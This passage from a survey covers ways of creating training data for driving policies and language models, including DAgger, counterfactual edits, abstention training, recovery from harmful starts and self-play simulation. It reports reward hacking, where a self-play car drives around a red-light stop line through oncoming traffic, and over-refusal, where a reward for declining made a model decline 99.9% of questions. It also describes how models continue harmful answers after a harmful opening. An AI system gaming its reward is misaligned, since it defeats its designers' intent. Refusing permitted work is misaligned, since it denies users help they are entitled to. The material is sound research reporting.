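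Gao and colleagues then tried to teach turning to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane but can't turn at junctions. They trained 5% of its parameters. Training on recorded drives, including some with the car shifted from its recorded position, raised its pass rate on turns in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. A second stage, using DAgger in AlpaSim, raised it to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the closed-loop turn training used only AlpaSim and one other set of reconstructed scenes.

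The DAgger stage also added hand-written rules for speed, so the researchers checked what had caused the improvement. The policy passed about as many turns without the rules, but its pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator without the examples from its own driving. The policy showed no clear advantage on the Odyssey streets that also appeared in the training data.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) describes the teacher for this policy, a program with access to the map and the line the human driver kept in the lane. From wherever the policy has taken the car, the program calculates a smooth path that corrects the car's position and direction within two to three seconds while limiting sideways acceleration. It gives no label if the car is more than 5 meters or 60 degrees off, or if the path back would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did.

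The policy learned only what the labels contained. The teacher's labels corrected the path but never included slowing down, and the policy hit vehicles in front of it in 15 of 433 scenes both before and after the DAgger stage.

### When lessons about injected errors don't carry over

After DAgger, the openpilot-based policy still failed a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim and about half in the other two simulators. Small errors inside junctions seemed to be the cause, so in the LaWanle study, Gao and colleagues gave the policy more practice correcting them. They pushed the car off its line at junctions, by up to 2 degrees or 0.875 meters once it was inside, and had the teacher label the way back. They collected 9,091 such situations, which made up a quarter of each training batch. As a control, they trained the same policy for just as long without the new data.

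On 27 turns with an injected push, the policy trained with recovery data drove 23 without incident, while the control drove 14. On turns without a push, the recovery data did not improve driving in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM the policy's pass rate was 17 percentage points lower than the control's.

Part of the reason was that the policy trained with recovery data had learned to rely on its planned route, which it receives as a line on the map. This line was always accurate in the recovery data, so steering toward it was an easy way to undo a push. When the researchers moved the line 1.75 meters to the side, the policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. On Odyssey, the route line often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the original policy had driven cleanly, the policy trained with recovery data drove 2 cleanly. It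 drove 11 cleanly when the researchers gave it an accurate line.

They next distorted the route line during recovery training so that the policy could not rely on it. Two policies trained this way passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns on Odyssey than the policies they had started from, but most of the gain came from the additional training. None of the policies trained with a distorted route was measurably better than a control trained for the same number of steps without new data.

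Injected errors can differ from a policy's own errors in several ways, any of which could explain why the skill did not carry over. For example, a policy that drifts in a junction has often misestimated something, such as how sharply the road bends, and will probably keep making the same mistake while trying to recover. An injected error can push the car off course even when the policy's estimate of the bend is accurate, so correcting it may not require a better estimate.

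Which errors matter also depends on the policy. Of the three models that failed turns after a 4-degree rotation, two failed only when the researchers rotated the car toward the inside of the bend, and one only when they rotated it toward the outside. Random perturbations in both directions produce many examples of errors that the policy already handles. ChauffeurNet randomly rotated the car by up to 60 degrees, far more than the few degrees that caused these failures.

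A real drift also builds up gradually and affects the car's speed and recent motion, which a sudden push may not reproduce. Yadav and colleagues add that perturbing a car can put it into a state no real car could reach. DAgger avoids these differences because the policy produces the errors itself, and each new round includes whatever errors remain.

The same caution applies to ChauffeurNet's perfect recoveries on the curve. Bansal and colleagues chose the starting errors there, as they had in training, so the test is closer to the one that produced 23 turns out of 27 than to a test of the model's own mistakes. The parked-car scenario is better evidence because no one introduced a starting error and M4 still did much better than the other models.

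Perturbed recordings nevertheless helped the openpilot-based policy at an earlier stage. Besides examples from the policy's own driving, its main training included 70,000 recorded frames with the car shifted by up to a meter or turned by a few degrees. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues removed each kind of example in turn from the final training. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AlpaSim score fell by about 12 points without the policy's own mistakes and by about 6 without the shifted frames. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that shifted frames cover the surroundings of every recorded position, while rollouts cover only the places where an earlier policy went.

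## Counterfactual examples that change one detail

The openpilot-based policy learned to rely on its route line because the line was accurate in every recovery example. Counterfactual augmentation is meant to prevent this kind of shortcut. Developers take a real example, change only the feature that should decide the answer, and change the answer to match. A model that relies on other features instead will give both examples the same answer and get one wrong.

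### When a model copies a symptom

Causal confusion, which Bansal and colleagues countered by hiding the car's past motion, may not show up when a model is tested on recorded data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on these images can learn to brake only when the light is on. It will match the driver on nearly every recorded frame, but on the road it will never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

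Counterfactual pairs break the false link between the light and braking. Suppose a dataset has 100 frames with a pedestrian ahead, the driver braking and the light on, and 100 frames with no pedestrian, no braking and the light off. The light and the pedestrian predict braking equally well. A program then copies every frame, adds or removes the pedestrian, changes the action to match, and leaves the light as it was. Now the light is on in 100 frames with braking and 100 without, so it no longer predicts braking, while the pedestrian still does in every frame.

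De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two policies with the same design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One also received the car's past positions. It predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other policy, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

Their own remedy was to train one policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the task itself, and keep the one that scored best. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of trial runs and worked better than hiding inputs at random. Counterfactual pairs, which they did not use, require no trial runs, but somebody has to know in advance which feature should decide the answer. That may be why each known form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, as *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual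 Imitation* (2026) notes. The exception is DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive.

### Edited movie reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers turn negative movie reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, with as few changes as possible. One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the movie 3 stars out of 10. A worker made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Because "sports" appears in both the negative and the positive version, a model can tell them apart only by the changed word and the rating.

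Models trained on the original reviews had learned to rely on many words that express no opinion. "Horror" counted toward a negative label and "romantic" toward a positive one. The editors had no reason to change such words, so adding the edited reviews to the training data canceled these associations. The table shows accuracy in percent for a support vector machine (SVM), which here weighs individual words, and for BERT, an early pretrained language model.

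| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The SVM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on edited ones. BERT had less room to improve, perhaps because pretraining had already weakened some of the false links. Replacing half of the original training reviews with edited ones lowered both models' scores on ordinary reviews by one to two points, but raised BERT's scores on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts by about four to five points. Each edit took a worker roughly five minutes and cost 65 cents.

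### When the edits are too alike

The benefit was harder to find in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models worse on difficult test cases.

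Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. A model that sees only edited pairs learns to ignore whatever the editor leaves unchanged, even details that matter. For example, if a picture caption mentions a lady and her two children, who are eating pizza, the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the caption. The model learns from such pairs that the verb decides the answer and that the number of children doesn't matter, because "two" appears under both labels. It will then miss the contradiction in a test sentence that says "three children".

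To measure this, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that type but only 55% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69% on the negation edits. Mixing more types of edits while keeping the total number of examples constant improved accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset.

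In practice, the crowd workers' edits weren't varied enough. They gave higher accuracy than ordinary examples on the unfamiliar dataset only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, and with RoBERTa they lowered accuracy there from 73.8% to 70.0%. They also strengthened an existing shortcut by making sentences with words like "not" even more likely to be contradictions. On test sentences where a negation was misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

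One response is to allow looser edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings these rewrites worked better for training than human edits did. Language models reduce the work of editing, but they make mistakes. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, report that a single attempt often fails to change the label, and that giving the model feedback over several rounds helps.

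Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit a trained model's inputs during use without changing the model. A second model rewrites each input to change the misleading feature, or shortcut, and the program takes a weighted average of the main model's predictions. The method was nearly as accurate as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut, but developers have to know what the shortcut is, and every question requires several extra model calls.

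### New instructions for recorded robots

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. The model can often guess the task from the image alone. A robot that sees a chest of drawers has probably been told to open a drawer, so the model can do well in training without using the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several leading models still scored highly on a standard benchmark after the researchers removed the instructions.

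Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, break this link by inventing other instructions for the same image. One recording shows a robot arm, some corn, a pot and a plate, with the instruction "put the corn in the pot". The counterfactual twin takes three steps:

1. A large vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes another possible task, "put the corn on the plate".
2. A smaller model turns the task into a simple command, "move the corn to the plate".
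3. A policy that already follows simple commands generates the movements, starting from the recorded image.

The training data now contains one image with two instructions and two different movements. A model that ignores the instruction cannot reproduce both.

The researchers explain the benefit with a formula from information theory. Let o be the image, l the instruction, a the movement and c the simple command that describes the movement. I(a; l | o) is the information that the instruction adds about the movement once the image is known, and H measures uncertainty. Then:

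I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

If every image comes with only one command, both terms on the right are zero, and the model may gain nothing from reading the instruction. If an image comes with four equally common commands and the instruction determines which one applies, the right side is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Glossop and colleagues treat this as a rough guide because it assumes that a model will use any informative instruction.

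They generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions and movements from 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. On six real tasks with distracting objects on the table, the model trained with these examples succeeded twice as often as one trained without them. When only one task was plausible, the two models did about equally well, which is consistent with the benefit coming from reading the instruction. A wheeled robot's success rate also roughly doubled across 27 navigation tasks.

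These gains came even though human judges rated only about 70% of the wheeled robot's counterfactual labels as correct. Some of the invented movements would probably have ended in a collision, but the robot still avoided obstacles well. When a person walked in front of it, however, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning tests and to 43% at night, because it often failed to return to its task after dodging the person. The researchers suggest that slow reactions or the training data may be to blame. CAST invents movements but not the images the robot would see after making them, so the invented examples stop before any recovery.

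*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) avoids inventing movements. When its method changes an instruction, it teaches the required skill from recordings of a robot performing that skill. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models with the opposite problem, in which a familiar instruction triggers a familiar movement even when the object is somewhere else. New instructions for the same image would not correct this, so the counterfactual twin would need to keep the instruction and move the object.

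Developers can't find such shortcuts just by asking a model to explain itself. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a test of driving models that answer questions in words. Their accuracy on cause-and-effect questions did not correlate with how accurately they predicted the car's path.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Human writers can't tell in advance when "I don't know" is the right answer, because that depends on which questions a particular model can answer. If they always write the correct answer, they may teach the model to guess when it can't answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases the training examples on the model's own mistakes. The researchers asked the model every question in a training set. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong,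 and fine-tuned the model on the result.

The skill carried over unevenly to new topics. Zhang and colleagues scored how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On factual questions from topics outside the training set, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77 with R-Tuning, up from 64 with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 75, down from 78.

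Later tests found that whether a model trained with R-Tuning declines a question also depends on why the question has no answer. In *TIAR* (2026), a newer model trained this way declined 96% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only 46% of unanswerable questions that rested on a false premise. A model can have high confidence in many facts about a subject and still fail to detect a false premise in a question about it.

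Counterfactual editing can deliberately make questions unanswerable. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a language model remove or blur a key fact in competition mathematics problems, and changed the correct answer to "I don't know". In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained in the usual way answered 37.

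Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged 87% of them correct. The team then used RL to train four models on either the original mathematics problems or a set with 10% of them replaced by edited ones. A model earned a point for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an edited one. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Test | Ordinary RL | RL with 10% edited problems |
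|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved grade-school problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solved a standard set of harder problems | 72% | 72% |
| Solved 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

Performance on factual questions improved even though all the training problems were mathematical. But Song and colleagues measured lost accuracy only on mathematics, so the 99% may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions. Each training problem came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. The smallest of the four models barely learned to decline mathematics problems. The scoring did not encourage the model to admit doubt on solvable problems, because a wrong guess was penalized no more than "I don't know".

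Rewarding abstention more broadly can make a model decline almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information before they answer. After SFT on data that included examples of declining, the models declined only 10 to 13% of the time, no matter how many such examples the data contained. With RL from scratch, a bonus of just 0.05 for declining made a model decline 99.9% of questions, because declining was easy and always brought some reward, while finding an answer was hard.

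A refusal is more useful to the user if it explains what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on the edited mathematics problems to decline first and then name the missing information or ask for it. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that current models are still poor at abstaining, that training on one subject often fails to carry over to others, and that later fine-tuning can weaken the skill.

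### Turning back after a bad start

A model may also need to stop partway through an answer that it should not have begun. People hardly ever demonstrate this, because someone who decides to refuse a harmful request doesn't write half of the harmful answer first. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affected the first few words of an answer. The rest was safe if those words were a refusal, but the model tended to continue if the answer started harmfully.

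They created the missing examples from 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal directly followed the request. In the other half, they cut off the harmful answer at a random point within its first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attached the refusal there. The resulting text reads strangely because the answer breaks off and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". The model received the harmful beginning as input and learned to produce only the refusal, much as ChauffeurNet learned only the way back from a drift.

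The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on these examples. To preserve its usual behavior, they also included harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, which received 80% of the weight. When the researchers began an answer with ten tokens of harmful text, the original model continued harmfully 51.5% of the time and the retrained model 2.9%. Because that test closely resembles the training, a second test provides better evidence. The researchers added no harmful text and only varied how randomly the model chose its words, so the model itself produced any harmful opening. Harmful answers to the same set of requests fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

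General helpfulness fell only slightly after retraining. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older reference model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. This comparison might not reveal over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, addressed over-refusal by inserting two kinds of flawed starts into the written reasoning of reasoning models. The inserted reasoning led toward compliance when the request was harmful and toward refusal when it was harmless. RL then rewarded the final answer, so the model had to depart from the flawed reasoning to score well.

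Ordinary RL with the same requests made one 8-billion-parameter model safer but lowered its helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 90.4 to 78.0. With planted starts in both directions, the score was 91.9, and the model answered safely after a planted bad start 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ordinary RL. The share of safe answers to disguised harmful requests with no planted start also rose from 72.9% to 88.8%, so the model had learned more than how to react to the planted text.

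Peng and colleagues found that planting a bad start in every harmful request undid part of the benefit. The model became less safe than when only some requests had one, because it no longer learned to begin well by itself. More planted starts also made it less helpful on harmless requests, so the researchers settled on planting them in half of the examples.

A model that recovers from a bad beginning still leaves that beginning in its answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes an alternative called resetting, in which the model learns to produce a special marker that deletes everything it has written so far and lets it start again.

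## Practicing in simulated worlds

In a closed-loop simulator, a policy can practice a near-crash from the first mistake to the recovery, whereas editing a recorded example changes what the policy sees at one moment. Developers have three main ways to create situations that no log contains. In self-play, copies of one policy drive among each other. A second method rebuilds recorded streets in 3D and changes the traffic in them. The newest method uses a generative world model, which generates what the car's sensors would detect next and can add a flood or a tornado on request. Self-play and rebuilt streets have both improved driving in published simulator tests. For generated worlds, developers have published mostly videos and measurements of image quality.

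### Copies of a policy as traffic

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy without any human examples. Their simulator, Gigaflow, represents traffic as objects moving on a map and draws no camera images, so it can simulate 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in total.

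A copy of the policy drives each car, and RL training rewards each copy for making progress and penalizes it for collisions and other faults. Nobody has to design the dangerous situations. At first the copies drive almost at random and constantly get into trouble. As they improve, each one faces more capable traffic.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. The policy also beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. But in the simulation it was driving among copies of itself, so the 17.5-year figure does not show how long it would go without an incident among human drivers.

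### Rules that the reward left out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy in a real car. Each training episode put 32 vehicles in a square 200 meters across. A vehicle earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached on its route and lost C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in meters per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. In a collision at 10 meters per second, a vehicle with a C of 1 lost 2 points, the value of eight waypoints, while one with a C of 0.1 lost 0.2 points, less than the value of a single waypoint. The random weights produced both careful and reckless drivers.

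The researchers trained two models, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and tested them in CARLA, a widely used simulator with its own maps and rules. On one set of routes, both scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The researchers then watched recordings of the failures.

Some of the car's 110 red-light violations were reward hacking, in which a policy scores well in a way its designers did not intend. The training simulator penalized the car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the violations, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not.

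The policy also drove past stop signs, because the reward had no term for them. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, and the researchers did not want the car to stop at an empty junction. In 62% of 117 violations, the car had no reason to wait for anyone. In 24% it yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

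The policy also didn't learn who has the right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. A copy of the policy on the side road can pull out safely if the copy on the main road is going to brake, but a human driver on the main road may not brake.

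The policy similarly depended on cooperation when overtaking. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming toward it. The policy and the oncoming car both braked in time, but then neither made room and the policy stayed stuck.

Developers could close the red-light loophole by also penalizing cars for driving through the junction on red. Yielding is harder to reward, because Sisask and colleagues have found no general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning such behavior from human driving.

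### Half an hour of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce human-like driving with very little human data. They first used behavior cloning to train a policy, called the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of recordings. The anchor drives poorly by itself. They then trained a second policy from scratch with about 63 years of simulated self-play. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and was penalized for acting differently from the anchor. Gigaflow had needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

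The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor takes action a in the present situation, and π(a) the probability that the new policy does. With the sum running over all possible actions, the divergence is:

D = Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a)/π(a))

Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap with 80% probability and drives through with 20% probability. If the new policy waits with 10% probability, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If it waits with 70% probability, D is about 0.03. The researchers calculate D in the situations that the new policy reaches by itself, so the anchor influences the policy there too.

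They tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes kept out of training. In each scene, a policy drove one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. For comparison, they tested SMART, an imitation model with some additional closed-loop training.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
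| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, although it left the road about twice as often. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%.

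Much of the difference came from how patiently the policies moved. RL favors quick rewards, so the policy without an anchor hurried through gaps and finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored one. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time.

### From boxes to camera images

A policy trained on exact positions can't drive from a camera, and training a large camera-based model by self-play RL would take far too much computation. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore divide the work into three steps:

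1. A small teacher learns by self-play RL from the exact positions of the road users and lanes, much as in Gigaflow.
2. A student learns from simple images in which vehicles are boxes and lane lines are flat strips. Copies of the student drive all the vehicles. As in OPTED, the teacher drives on from each situation they reach to supply the target path.
3. The researchers pair real camera images with box images of the same scenes. They freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain the part that processes images, until a real image leads to nearly the same internal features and the same plan as its box version.

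The second step is DAgger with self-play traffic. In a test with a small image-based model, it needed about 1/3,000 as many steps as reinforcement learning to reach a given score.

On HUGSIM, a model that produces one plan at a time scored 33.2 out of 100 after the three steps, compared with 20.7 after behavior cloning on human drives. Without matching the internal features, the score fell to 18.5, and to 15.8 when the planning part could also change. A model trained by behavior cloning in the box world, then adapted to real images in the same way, scored 18.6. One trained by DAgger with the student driving only one car scored 30.1. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore came from practicing on the student's own mistakes, and a smaller part from using copies as traffic.

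A version of the self-play model that chooses among 64 plans also beat its human-trained counterpart on average, but on HUGSIM's hardest scenes it scored 21.6 and the human-trained model scored 32.5. In those scenes it often yielded to aggressive vehicles and got stuck, while the human-trained model drove fast enough to get away from them. Over the whole test, the human-trained model averaged 5.3 meters per second when it collided, and the self-play model averaged 2.0.

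Box images do not contain debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather, so the student cannot learn from them how to respond to these.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a method that needs no simulated images. Each frame of a driving log contains camera images and the positions of everything around the car. An RL teacher plans a path from the positions, and the student learns to produce the same path from the images. Students trained this way scored 93.6 on NAVSIM, slightly below the 93.9 scored by students trained on human paths. When the teacher also showed how to reach destinations that the human driver had not chosen, which no recording could provide, the students scored 94.4.

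Xiaomi has also run the teacher in a small fleet of real cars, using positions from the cars' own detection software. It released a video of a drive on a crowded street but no figures on how often a person had to take over.

### Editing reconstructed scenes

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates practice on situations that a trained policy handles badly. According to OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine* dataset page, the policy itself identifies these scenes in real driving logs. The researchers rebuild them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small colored blobs that a program can draw from new viewpoints. Another model varies how the surrounding traffic behaves, for example by making a vehicle cut in more dangerously. The policy then trains in these variations with RL.

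For a policy first trained on 50,000 scenes, this improved closed-loop driving in rare, dangerous scenes about as much as adding 14 times more ordinary data would have. Each test lasts only four seconds, and a policy passes if it stays on the road without a collision. The team also retrained a Huawei production system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. The system's collision rate fell by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 scenarios in Huawei's simulator.

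On the road, the retrained system drove about 200 kilometers in Shanghai without a person taking over. That distance is too short to reveal much about rare failures. A car that needed help every 67 kilometers on average would still complete 200 kilometers without help about 5% of the time.

### Generating scenes from prompts

Reconstruction requires a recording of the place, and the picture breaks down if the car moves too far from the recorded path. A generative world model instead draws on what it has learned from many other videos. In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive 3D worlds. Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's actions, the arrangement of roads and road users, or a written prompt. The model produces camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements Waymo's cars make with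 lasers. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would detect there.

Waymo's videos of a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded street with floating furniture show that its model can generate scenes its fleet has never recorded. Waymo says its driving system practices difficult situations in simulation before meeting them on the road, but the company does not explain in its announcement what supplies the learning signal or compare driving before and after practice in generated scenes. Waymo's robotaxis have made mistakes on real roads, including around school buses.

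*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar model in more technical detail. AlpaSim tracks where everything is and moves the car according to the policy's plan. OmniDreams receives these positions as a simple drawing of boxes and lines, along with a text prompt and its own recent frames, and generates the next camera images. It learned from about 21,000 hours of recorded driving in 15 countries. The single-camera version generates 68 frames per second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a policy to drive in real time.

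The model only supplies images, so training a policy in its worlds still requires a reward or a teacher. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams itself into a driving policy by training it to predict the car's path as well as the video. In simulations of 574 recorded scenes, this policy had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model about five times its size. Learning to predict video thus seems like good preparation for driving. The policy did not practice in generated scenes, so the result does not measure the value of doing so.

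Generative models can also have the same gaps as the data they are meant to supplement. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues note that driving world models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent dangerous or unskilled behavior. A model trained on hardly any skids may generate the start of one correctly but then show the car recovering when it should have spun.

### Appearance, physics and other people's reactions

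The realism gap is any difference between invented and real situations that changes what a model does. Driving simulations can differ from real driving in how the world looks, how vehicles move, and how other road users react. For example, a simulated street can look realistic even though its cars never brake for anyone.

NVIDIA measures appearance partly with the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistics of generated and real videos. It also runs ordinary detection software on the generated images to check whether it finds the cars and lanes where the simulator put them. On one of these detection measures, where 1 is perfect, the vehicle score rose from 0.22 for an intermediate version of OmniDreams to 0.40 for the final one. The comparison includes no score for real video, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between generated and real video remains. Detection software may also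 ignore details that affect a driving policy. Models in the LaWanle study tended to do best on their home simulator.

Improving the simulated images can narrow the gap in appearance between simulation and reality. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to remove the blur and ghosting that appear when a car leaves the recorded path in a reconstructed scene. Rowe and colleagues instead train the student to extract the same features from simulated and real images, so the simulated images don't need to be realistic.

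Errors in physics show up when a policy moves to a simulator where cars handle differently. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp curves at impossible speeds, so Sisask and colleagues added a limit on tire grip. A car can take a curve of radius r at up to √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 meters per second squared. The researchers drew μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, so the top speed on a curve with a radius of 20 meters ranges from 42 to 57 kilometers per hour.

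They also made each vehicle steer and accelerate up to 10% more or less than the policy intended. The policy could not see any of these values, so it had to learn to drive in a way that worked for all of them. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA because it steered too much or too little.

Another test counts movements that a real car could not make. The Tartu models made such movements 0.1% of the time, but recorded human drives scored 4.3% on the same test. Those drives were in real cars, so the test probably also picks up errors in the recordings or in its own model of a car.

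Simulators also simplify how different road users move. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that all road users in Gigaflow move in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) describes self-play in which cars, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own rewards, goals and way of moving.

Researchers often use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to measure whether simulated road users behave like people. It runs each scene 32 times and scores how well the simulated speeds, distances and positions on the road match what people did in the recording. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, self-play alone scored 0.680, and adding 30 minutes of human driving data raised this to 0.725. SMART scored 0.755 even though it caused more collisions, so driving that scores as realistic is not necessarily safe.

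The score can also penalize reasonable behavior. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while the simulated driver safely continued straight and received a low score for it. If a sensor error makes a recorded car appear to leave the road, a simulated car scores better by doing the same.

Their own method anchors self-play to a larger model trained on human driving. The anchor does not have to be very good, since one that scored only 0.64 for realism produced a policy that scored 0.73. The remaining gap was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, and the score does not measure whether pedestrians keep to sidewalks and crosswalks.

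Replayed traffic does not react, so a recorded car may drive into a policy-driven car that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count at-fault collisions separately. They also trained policies by RL against replayed traffic alone. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove all the vehicles.

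A benchmark with simple traffic may not reward a policy for learning to deal with realistic traffic. *DriveZero* reports that self-play training helped little on nuPlan, a benchmark whose reacting cars use a fixed rule for following the car ahead. Xiaomi still uses self-play for its real cars because it expects copies of the policy to respond more naturally than cars that follow this rule.

Chang and colleagues tested whether more reactive traffic changes which driving software looks best. They scored 38 driving programs in replayed traffic, in traffic from a leading imitation model, and in traffic from their own policy. Scores in their own traffic agreed least with the replay scores. They interpret this as a sign that their simulated drivers react more, but it could also mean that those drivers react in ways people would not. Settling this would require tests with human drivers who can respond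 to the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues also say it is an open question how well their results would carry over to real roads.

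## Critique and grading against written principles

No program can calculate whether a chatbot gave a good answer to a question about theft the way a simulator can detect a collision. Developers of language models can instead write down principles and have a model apply them, either to rewrite bad answers as training examples or to grade answers during RL. Nobody has to demonstrate the right behavior, but the model that applies the principles can have the same blind spots as the one it corrects.

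### Turning a bad draft into an example

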